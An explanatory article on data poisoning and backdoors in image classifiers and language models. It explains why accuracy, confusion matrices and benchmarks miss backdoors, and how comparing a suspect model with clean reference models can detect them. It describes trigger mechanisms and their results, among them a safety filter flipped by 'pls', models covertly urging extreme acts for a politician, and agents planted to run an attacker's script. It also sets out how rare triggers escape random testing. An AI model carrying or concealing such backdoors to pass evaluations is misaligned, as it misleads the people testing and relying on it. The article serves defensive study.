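# Detecting data poisoning by comparing a model with a clean reference model

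## Data poisoning, backdoors and the ways a model is tested

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. In its most troublesome form, the model works normally almost all the time but has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. Ordinary tests seldom include that condition, so a poisoned model can pass them. One way to look for poisoning is to compare the suspect model with a clean reference model, which the tester trusts not to be poisoned, and study where they differ.

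### Training, fine-tuning and the base model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly running the model on batches of examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures. A language model learns from text split into word fragments called tokens, and is first trained to predict the next token. Programmers don't write the trained model's behaviour as rules, so no one can check it by reading the code.

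Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to turn the model into a helpful assistant or fit it to a particular job. The model they start fine-tuning from is called the base model. The term is relative, so if a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded chat assistant on its own letters, that assistant is the base model for the hospital's version. Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages.

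### Spoiling a model and planting a backdoor

The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or altering examples. If the attacker controls the model's weights directly, NIST calls the attack model poisoning. Someone who receives only the finished model may be unable to tell which of the two took place.

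Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. Early attacks on spam filters, for example, increased the number of legitimate messages a filter blocked until the filter was useless. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists with the same aim for chatbots. NIST notes that standard performance figures usually reveal such damage, because the model gets worse on all inputs, including the ones in the test.

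A backdoor ties one behaviour to a trigger, the condition that activates it, and leaves general performance intact. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and changes the model's answer on a few inputs chosen in advance. The standard example of a backdoor is from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues trained a system to find US road signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They then trained further copies on data that included pictures of stop signs with a small sticker added, labelled as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a yellow square, the poisoned system classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the system trained on clean data. The version with a flower sticker scored 90.2% on unmarked pictures. Gu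 and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs

The attack success rate on inputs with the trigger means little without the same measurement on inputs that lack it. A broken classifier that labels every picture "speed limit" would score 100% on both, even though it has no backdoor.

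Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model's backdoor as, in effect, an instruction learned in training to do a particular thing when a particular phrase appears. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored language models to test detectors. Some of these models are safety filters that must label each request "safe" or "unsafe". Such a model labels a question about what one could use to poison someone "unsafe", but labels the same question "safe" when the word "pls" is added.

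A trigger can also be a topic. In another group of the ToxScreen models, any question that touches on a certain famous person gets an answer hostile to that person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made the trigger a kind of user. They fine-tuned open models to urge users towards extreme, harmful acts in favour of one politician, but only when the conversation showed that the user already held extreme views useful to that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. Searching for odd strings of characters will not find a backdoor of this sort.

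### Accuracy, the confusion matrix and error rates

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back some labelled data, run the trained model on it and count. Suppose a road-sign classifier sees 300 test pictures, a hundred of each class, with these (invented) results:

| True class | Predicted: stop | Predicted: speed limit | Predicted: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed limit | 5 | 88 | 7 |
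| Warning | 3 | 6 | 91 |

This is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the pictures from one true class, each column holds the pictures the model assigned to one class, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total, here 269 of 300, or 89.7%. Unlike the accuracy figure, the other cells show which classes the model confused. For instance, it mistook six stop signs for speed-limit signs.

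Two more rates describe one class at a time. The true positive rate for stop signs is the share of real stop signs that the classifier labels correctly, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of all other signs that it wrongly labels as stop signs, here 8 of 200, or 4%. None of these numbers measures how the classifier handles a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, because the test included no such pictures.

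Language models write text, which has no fixed list of classes, so developers test them mostly on benchmarks. These are published sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and the score is again the share the model gets right. To make a confusion matrix, someone must first sort the model's answers into a few kinds, such as "complied" and "refused".

The same two rates apply to detectors of poisoned models. A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. (Some detectors judge single inputs instead, and their rates are defined the same way.) A detector that flags 45 of 50 poisoned models and 10 of 200 clean ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A company that runs this detector on 1,000 downloaded models, one of them poisoned, should expect about 50 false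 alarms and at most one correct detection.

### Who could poison a model, and what the defender holds

An outsider can try to poison a model by publishing text or images on the open web, where they may be collected as training data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, for about $60. Because developers filter what they collect, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text survives collection and filtering. It concludes that public discussion areas on ordinary websites are a workable way to get planted text into training data. The outsider has no control over the model's design, the rest of the data or the later training. The defender is the developer, who holds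 the data, the weights and the training recipe. This is the best position a defender can have, but the developer must still find a handful of bad documents among many millions.

A supplier controls much more. Gu and colleagues described a customer who specifies the network, sends it out for training, and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on held-back data reaches an agreed threshold. The supplier may alter the data, the training settings or the weights themselves, as long as the model passes that one check. Anyone who downloads a ready-made model from a public repository is in much the same position. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as current threats to coding assistants that could let attackers run their own code on the victim's machine. The customer typically has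 the weights and perhaps the public base model, but not the data used for fine-tuning. If the supplier offers the model only as an online service, the customer has only query access, which means sending inputs and receiving outputs.

The insider works for the developer or one of its contractors, and may be able to reach the data, the training code, the weights and the records of all three. The developer nominally still holds everything, but Hughes and colleagues point out that the attacker might have deleted the poisoned data before anyone looks. They assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a trusted reference model. This assumption is sensible wherever the suspect had access to the archive.

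### How much poison it takes

It used to seem that an outsider would have to plant a very large amount of text to poison a large model. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. The study was done jointly by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

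The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. To test the attack, they compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

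The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on, and the amount of clean text around them made little difference. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed that backdoor's success rate.

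The figure of 250 documents has been taken to show more than the experiment supports. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and Anthropic explains that the team chose it partly because it can be measured straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning. The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly points out that these results do not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for stealing data.

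*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up a year later, filled part of the gap. It poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them with clean data into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The planted behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's script, survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model did this on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. A prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command, which favours the attacker but is realistic for an agent in constant use. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the rate was only 1.4%, in a single training run, although this was ten times the well-known figure of 250 documents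 and the planted behaviour was more harmful. The file-path result is more worrying because the victim's own folders supply the trigger, whereas NIST's taxonomy assumes that a backdoor attacker must also tamper with the inputs at the time of use to put it there.

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, and a few poisoned examples can have a large effect. In the benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, gave a mean attack success rate of 38.8% across twelve models. Mixing in more clean data doesn't reliably help. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on poisoned examples alone and got harmful answers about 7% of the time, roughly the same rate as before fine-tuning. When clean examples of a contrasting kind made up 80% of the mix, the rate in the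 presence of the trigger rose to 16%. A developer therefore can't infer much about the danger from knowing that only a small share of the data is suspect.

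## Why accuracy and the confusion matrix can look normal in a poisoned model

A test score describes how a model behaves on the test inputs. If almost none of those inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoored model handles the rest as well as a clean model would, the two models get almost the same score. The scores may differ more if the trigger is common in the test data, the attack changes the model's other behaviour, or the test labels are wrong.

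Published attacks mostly support this argument. Besides their road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues put backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making it mistake one digit for another. The error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean classifier's, and sometimes slightly below it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports similar results for face recognition. Five poisoned examples planted a backdoor that worked every time, while accuracy on the standard test stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for the clean model.

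### How far a backdoor can lower accuracy

Let p be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. Accuracy on the whole test is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on inputs without the trigger + p × accuracy on inputs with it

Researchers call the first of the two accuracies clean accuracy. If the backdoored model's clean accuracy equals that of a clean model, any loss must come from the second term:

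loss = p × (clean model's accuracy on triggered inputs − backdoored model's accuracy on triggered inputs)

The backdoor can lower test accuracy by at most p, the fraction of test inputs that contain the trigger. If one test input in a thousand contains it, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, however harmful the planted behaviour is.

Take a test of 10,000 images, with 1,000 in each of ten classes. A clean model labels 95% of them correctly, and the trigger has no effect on it. One image in each class happens to contain the trigger, so p is 0.001. The backdoored model puts all ten of these images in the attacker's target class. Nine of those answers are wrong, but the tenth image really does belong to the target class, so accuracy on the triggered images is 10%. For the whole test:

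0.999 × 95% + 0.001 × 10% = 94.915%

Accuracy has fallen by about 0.09 points. (The lucky tenth image is the reason why researchers leave the target class out when they measure attack success, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains.)

Chance alone produces bigger differences than that. The 10,000 images are only a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000), or 0.22 points, more than twice the loss from the backdoor. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. The test would have to include about 50 triggered images for the backdoor to cause a loss that large.

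Many language-model benchmarks have far fewer than 10,000 items. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. Two models that score around 50% on it must differ by about 11 points before a simple comparison of their scores is statistically significant (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). A backdoor could cause a gap that wide only if more than a fifth of the problems contained the trigger.

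### What the confusion matrix averages away

The backdoor can also be hard to see in a confusion matrix, even though this kind of backdoor pushes every triggered image into the same column. In the example, the clean model makes 500 errors. If they are spread evenly over the ten classes, about 50 are in the target class's column, and the backdoor adds only nine more.

| Images from the other nine classes | Number | Labelled as the target class | Share |
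|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 8,991 | about 50 | 0.6% |
| With the trigger | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Both together | 9,000 | about 59 | 0.7% |

Anyone who saw the first two rows separately would spot the backdoor at once. The confusion matrix contains only the last row, because it groups images by class, not by whether they contain the trigger. The nine extra errors are also hard to notice because each falls in a different cell, where the clean model already had five or six errors.

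A count that averages 50 typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 50) from one sample to the next, so a clean model would reach 59 or more errors in that column slightly more than one time in ten. The tester also has to check all ten columns, because they don't know which class the attacker chose. More often than not, a clean model will have at least one column that high.

*Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (Roychoudhury and Veldanda, 2023) reports confusion matrices from a poisoning experiment, averaged over five trials. The researchers added a joke rhyme to the end of 10% of the spam messages in a training set and relabelled those messages as legitimate.

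| | Clean filter | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail let through | 594 | 600 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 10 | 4 |
| Spam let through | 9 | 11 |
| Spam blocked | 148 | 145 |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Share of spam with the rhyme let through | 12.1% | 100% |

A customer choosing between these filters by their confusion matrices would probably take the backdoored one, because it blocks six fewer legitimate messages and misses only two more spam messages. Only the last row reveals the attack, and the customer can't measure it without knowing the rhyme.

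That row also includes a clean filter because some marked spam gets through even without poisoning. When Roychoudhury and Veldanda used a quotation from Blaise Pascal as the trigger, the backdoored filter let through 99.4% of the marked spam. The clean filter let through 24.5%, presumably because a quotation makes a message look more like ordinary mail.

Experiments on backdoors avoid this averaging by using two test sets. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the ordinary test data and a second set of test images from outside the target class, each with a small white square stamped in the corner. The experimenters can make the second set because they planted the backdoor, but a defender has only the ordinary test data.

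### How many random tests it takes to meet the trigger

Suppose the tester draws inputs at random from the same mix that the model will receive in use, and a share p of them contain the trigger. One input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n inputs all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input, that probability has to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

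The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that appears in one input per thousand, and about three million if the trigger appears in one input per million.

By the same rule, if a model answers 1,273 random questions without misbehaving, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.24% of such questions.

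A service that answers ten million requests a day would meet a one-in-a-million trigger about ten times a day, but a test of 10,000 random requests would have only about a 1% chance of containing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this gap between small tests and mass use by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each test query. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the method can forecast the worst case for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

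This works when some of the test queries already come close to producing the behaviour. With a precise backdoor, there may be no such queries. Souly and colleagues tested one of their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the trigger. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the real trigger, but the similar phrases failed to activate the backdoor 93% of the time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists other ways to estimate rare behaviour with fewer random tests, including some that use a model's internal activity, but these methods also need a signal to guide the search.

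The estimate of 3 ÷ p tests is also optimistic. If the planted behaviour appears on only a share s of triggered inputs, the tester needs about 3 ÷ (p × s) tests to see it once, which is 4.3 ÷ p at the 70% that Lamerton and Roger measured for their politically loyal models. Someone must then recognise the answer as wrong. If the trigger is a random string that no ordinary user would type, p is practically zero and random testing won't find it.

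### When the test data come from the poisoned source

Developers often make a test set by setting aside a random part of their collected data. If the attacker poisoned the data before the split, some poisoned examples end up in the test set. It then contains stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit". When the backdoored model classifies these signs as speed limits, its answers match the labels, so they count as correct and appear on the diagonal of the confusion matrix.

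Poisoned images in the test set can make a backdoored model look better than a clean one. Suppose 1% of the test images have the trigger and the attacker's label, and both models classify 95% of the others correctly. The backdoored model gives the attacker's label for every poisoned image, so it scores 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 100%, or 95.05%. The clean model gives the true class for most of them, which counts as an error, so it scores about 94.1%. With 10,000 test images, this difference of nearly one percentage point is well beyond sampling error.

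An attacker could tamper with the validation data as well as the training data in several ordinary ways. A customer who downloads a model may download the validation data from the same place. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), the attacker is one of the anonymous workers a company pays to label its images, and plants a backdoor by giving wrong labels alone. That study measures the result on correctly labelled test data, but a company that buys all its labels from the same workers may not have any. An insider with access to the archive could alter both sets of data.

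The remedy is to have separate people collect and label some of the test data. This makes the labels trustworthy, but the test then probably won't contain the trigger.

### Triggers that occur in ordinary data

An attacker who uses a common word as the trigger runs a greater risk that ordinary test data will contain it. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses such triggers on models that take both pictures and text. The chosen word already appeared in 219 of the 4,067 validation items (5%) in one image-search dataset and 491 of 6,016 (8%) in another. At 5%, a tester needs only about 60 random items for a 95% chance of finding the trigger at least once. In a third dataset, of questions about medical images, only about 20 items contained the word, so the researchers had to create more.

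If 8% of the test items contained the trigger word, a backdoor that always worked would take nearly eight points off the score of a model that was otherwise 95% accurate. Anyone who knew roughly what the score should be would notice. The researchers moved every item containing the word out of the clean validation set, so the published results report the two kinds of item separately. An ordinary tester would leave them mixed, and the drop would show in the overall score.

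However, the share of triggered inputs in a test can be very different from their share in use. The file paths that triggered Hu and colleagues' backdoor are common in an agent's working folders, but a benchmark of exam questions may not contain any. This is ideal for an attacker because the backdoor activates often in use but never in the test.

### Attacks that change other behaviour

Some attacks do visibly reduce accuracy on clean inputs. One of Gu and colleagues' poisoned road-sign systems used a picture of a bomb as its trigger. Its accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the clean system, although average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%. The training data included stop signs mislabelled as speed-limit signs, the target class. A tester who read the confusion matrix row by row might have noticed the drop if they had per-class errors from another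 version of the model to compare with.

A careful attacker can avoid most of the added errors on unmarked images. In one attack on a digit classifier, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model label every marked digit as the next one up, and no digit's error rate on unmarked images changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. They found that errors on unmarked images increase with the share of marked images in the training set. A malicious supplier who notices these errors before delivery can therefore retrain the model with fewer marked images.

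A clean model can also score lower than a poisoned one, so a tester who treats a low score as a sign of tampering may reject the wrong model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 1,000 clean examples and another on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. They then tested the original model and both copies on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the original got 95% right, the poisoned copy 75% and the clean copy 50%. The order was the same on the two other question-answering benchmarks. Part of the drop came from the format, since neither fine-tuning set contained multiple-choice questions and the copies had trouble answering with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned copy may have done better than the clean one because its training examples were more varied.

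### Medical models that pass medical benchmarks

The best-known example of poisoned language models with normal scores comes from medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. The researchers trained models from scratch, replacing part of the clean text with false medical articles written by a chatbot. Some models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 31 billion tokens, and others had 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 105 billion tokens.

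The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%. According to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, this was one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles about vaccines that cost five dollars to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. The researchers measured this by reading hundreds of passages the models wrote in reply to short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety" or "risks".

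The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the benchmarks. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues list two tests of general language ability and five medical tests. The medical tests include 1,273 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA, 4,183 similar questions from MedMCQA and 500 questions about research abstracts from PubMedQA. Language models tend to choose an answer because of its position in the list, so the researchers ran the questions with the choices in every possible order and averaged the results. This removes one source of error from the score, but it doesn't add questions about the poisoned topic.

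This attack has no secret trigger. The false articles were about vaccines, and the exams cover the whole of medicine, so the dilution formula applies with "questions about vaccines" in place of "triggered inputs". Two of the medical tests have fewer than 300 questions, so their standard errors are about three points. Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on licensing questions, in which case their scores could not have fallen much.

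The evidence of harm at the lowest dose is modest. Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives its P value as 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in 26. Carew also points out that the study used only one training dataset. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal, which the data support. The road-sign system with the bomb sticker shows that *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* goes too far in describing compromised models in general as indistinguishable from benign ones under standard testing.

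### A three-point gap on MedQA

A second medical study published its benchmark scores in a form that allows a closer look. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes. For one task, the model had to say whether each patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine. One copy learned from normal answers and the other from answers that argued against the vaccine. On 200 or so further patients, the clean copy recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned copy in 20.4%. The researchers did the same for prescribing, where the poisoned answers added a dangerous combination of drugs, and for ordering diagnostic tests, where they added needless scans. They then gave all six models the standard benchmarks, with these scores in per cent:

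| Task used in fine-tuning | MedQA, clean | MedQA, poisoned | MedMCQA, clean | MedMCQA, poisoned | PubMedQA, clean | PubMedQA, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.93 | 78.87 | 73.58 | 69.88 | 64.30 | 62.30 |
| Prescribing | 80.83 | 80.20 | 73.06 | 71.72 | 67.70 | 61.20 |
| Ordering tests | 80.20 | 81.46 | 72.36 | 72.70 | 61.60 | 64.30 |

Yang and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned models as similar. On MedQA, the vaccine models differ by 3.06 points, with standard errors of 1.08 and 1.15. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.08² + 1.15²) = 1.58 points. The difference is 1.94 times that, just below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

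But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Wang shows that a paired comparison, which looks at the difference question by question, removes much of the shared variation:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Across many pairs of models, he found that the paired standard error is usually about equal to the standard error of one model's score. Here that would be about 1.1 points, and the gap would be a convincing 2.7 standard errors. Yang and colleagues published only the separate standard errors, so readers can't calculate the paired one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare models also report the paired differences and their standard errors.

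*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the same were true here, the unpaired standard error would be between 2.6 and 3.9 points, and the gap would be unremarkable.

Even if the two models' scores certainly differed, that would not show that poison caused the difference. The standard errors don't cover variation between training runs, and the table has only one model of each kind. The three clean models range from 61.6% to 67.7% on PubMedQA, a six-point spread without any poison. The poisoned model for ordering tests beat its clean partner on all three benchmarks. The result most likely to reflect real damage is the poisoned vaccine model's score on MedMCQA, which is 3.7 points below its clean partner's and 2.5 points below the lowest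 clean model's. One such result among nine comparisons justifies little more than further investigation.

A hospital that had bought only the poisoned vaccine model could not see these gaps. It would see a MedQA score of 78.87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76.6% to 81.1%, which is not suspicious on its own. The 81.93% comes from a second model, which the researchers trained in the same way on clean answers. The original GPT-4o's published score would be a poor substitute, because harmless fine-tuning can also change a score a lot. For example, it lowered the score of Souly and colleagues' clean copy from 95% to 50%.

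Testing the vaccine advice directly would help, but the result would still need a baseline for comparison. A model that recommends vaccination to 20.4% of patients looks alarming next to one that recommends it to 99.5%. But Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, recommended the vaccine to 8.0% of patients before Yang and colleagues modified it.

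## What a clean reference model is and what a difference from it shows

Yang and colleagues' poisoned vaccine model appears less favorable to vaccines than their clean copy of GPT-4o, but more favorable than the unmodified Llama-2 70B. Both references are free of the poison, but a useful reference must also resemble the suspect model in most other ways, or the tester must know how much of the difference has other causes.

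### Kinds of reference model

The easiest good reference to get is usually the suspect model's base model. Anyone can download it if its developer has published the weights, but the developer of a proprietary assistant normally keeps the base model private. The base model is free of any poison introduced during fine-tuning, because its developer finished it before fine-tuning began. Comparing the two models doesn't protect against poison from pretraining, which both contain, and the tester has to rely on the supplier to name the right base model.

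When a developer updates a model regularly, an earlier version can also serve as a reference, because it cannot contain poison that entered later. This requires only that someone stored a copy. A company that runs the model on its own machines can do so, but a customer who can only query the model loses the old version when the supplier withdraws it.

A clean twin is a model trained on trusted data with the same recipe as the suspect model. Apart from the data, the two differ only in random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training a twin costs as much as training the suspect model did, which many developers can afford for fine-tuning but few can for pretraining a large model. The tester needs the complete recipe and data that someone has checked or collected independently, and the twin is only as trustworthy as those data. A pool of clean twins is several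 such models trained with different random choices, and it costs several times as much.

Outsiders can rarely train a clean reference model in the same way as the model they want to check, because they usually have neither its data nor its training procedure. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models for hire. The authority supplies the data and specifies the training procedure, so it can use both to train clean models on its own machines and compare them with the model the company delivers.

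A matched control is a model trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. Making one requires an extra training run and knowledge of the attack. Researchers use matched controls to test detectors. A model that has often seen a strange phrase in training may process it unusually even if it learned nothing harmful, so a detector that flags both the backdoored model and its control is detecting the phrase rather than the backdoor. Yang and colleagues' clean copies are close to matched controls, although their attack had no trigger.

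The last resort is an unrelated public model, such as Llama-2 70B in the vaccine example. Anyone can get one for little or no money. The reason to trust it is that an attacker who tampered with the suspect model probably had no access to another company's model. However, both models could still have been trained on poisoned web pages.

### Four causes of a difference

When a suspect and its reference behave differently, the difference can have four causes:

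difference = intended training + random variation + mismatch of recipe + poison

The causes can interact, so this is a way of keeping accounts and not an exact sum. Intended training is whatever the supplier openly set out to teach. Random variation is what would differ between two honest runs of the same recipe. A mismatch of recipe is any other harmless difference in how people made the two models, such as longer training or a different selection of data. Each kind of reference removes different parts:

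| Reference | Intended training | Random variation | Mismatch of recipe | Poison that can show up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fine-tuning remains | Small, from fine-tuning only | None | Poison added in fine-tuning |
| Earlier version | Recent training remains | Small, from recent training only | None, unless the recipe changed | Poison added since that version |
| Clean twin | Removed | Remains | Removed if the recipe is exact | Poison missing from the twin's data |
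| Pool of clean twins | Removed | Remains, but the tester can measure it | Removed if the recipe is exact | Poison missing from the twins' data |
| Matched control | Removed | Remains | Removed | The planted answers, without the effect of the trigger's presence |
| Unrelated public model | Remains | Remains | Remains, and is often the largest part | Poison the two models do not share |

Comparing the suspect model with its base model shows everything that fine-tuning changed, most of which is harmless. Comparing it with a clean twin removes the harmless changes but adds random variation from a second training run. Fine-tuning the twin from the suspect's own base model reduces this variation, but any poison in that base model will then be in both models, so the comparison will not show it.

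If training were exactly repeatable, the customer could retrain the model and compare the weights, and any difference would mean that the supplier had departed from the recipe. Berta and colleagues assume that suppliers cannot guarantee this, or can do so only at a high cost, because parallel computation is unpredictable and small numerical differences arise. A dishonest supplier can then pass off the effects of poison as random variation.

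Training magnifies these small differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a very different final model. Fixing only some of the random choices reduces the variation only slightly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured final loss, a measure of prediction error, within groups of five small language models. Its standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

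The variation also affects behaviour that matters for safety. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models pretrained separately on the same data are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass safety training), while copies fine-tuned separately from one base model are vulnerable to nearly the same ones.

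### Why one reference gives no scale

With only one clean twin, the tester can measure how much the suspect differs from it but can't tell whether that difference is unusually large. Suppose the two models disagree on 4% of the test pictures. That is ordinary if clean twins trained with the same recipe usually disagree with each other on 3 to 5%, but it deserves investigation if they usually disagree on less than 1%. The tester can find out which is true only by training more clean twins and comparing them with one another.

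The error bars on a benchmark score leave out the variation between training runs, so they understate how much two clean models can differ. In one fine-tuning project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. If the same were true of Yang and colleagues' vaccine models, each MedQA score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between runs. The difference between two clean models would then have a standard deviation of √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points, which is close to the 3.06-point gap between their clean and poisoned models.

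In Berta and colleagues' procedure, the tester chooses a distance between models, such as the share of inputs they label differently. The suspect's score is the median of its distances from all the clean models in the pool. The tester scores each clean model in the same way against the other clean models, which shows how far from the pool a clean model normally lies. The tester must leave out each clean model's distance from itself, which is zero and would make the clean models look closer together than they are.

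To set the threshold, the tester also trains some deliberately poisoned models and chooses the value that maximises

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The tester has to invent the backdoors in the poisoned models because the supplier's is unknown, so the true positive rate may not be the same for a different attack. A tester could set the threshold using only the clean models, but then couldn't estimate how many poisoned models the test would catch. Berta and colleagues used 14 clean and 14 poisoned image classifiers, and their method often separated the two groups completely. Some earlier methods, which train a second classifier to recognise poisoned models, needed more than 1,000 models.

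### What zero false alarms proves

Fourteen clean models are enough to show roughly how much clean models vary, but too few to establish a low false positive rate. If a test raises no false alarms on n independent clean models, the tester can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n.

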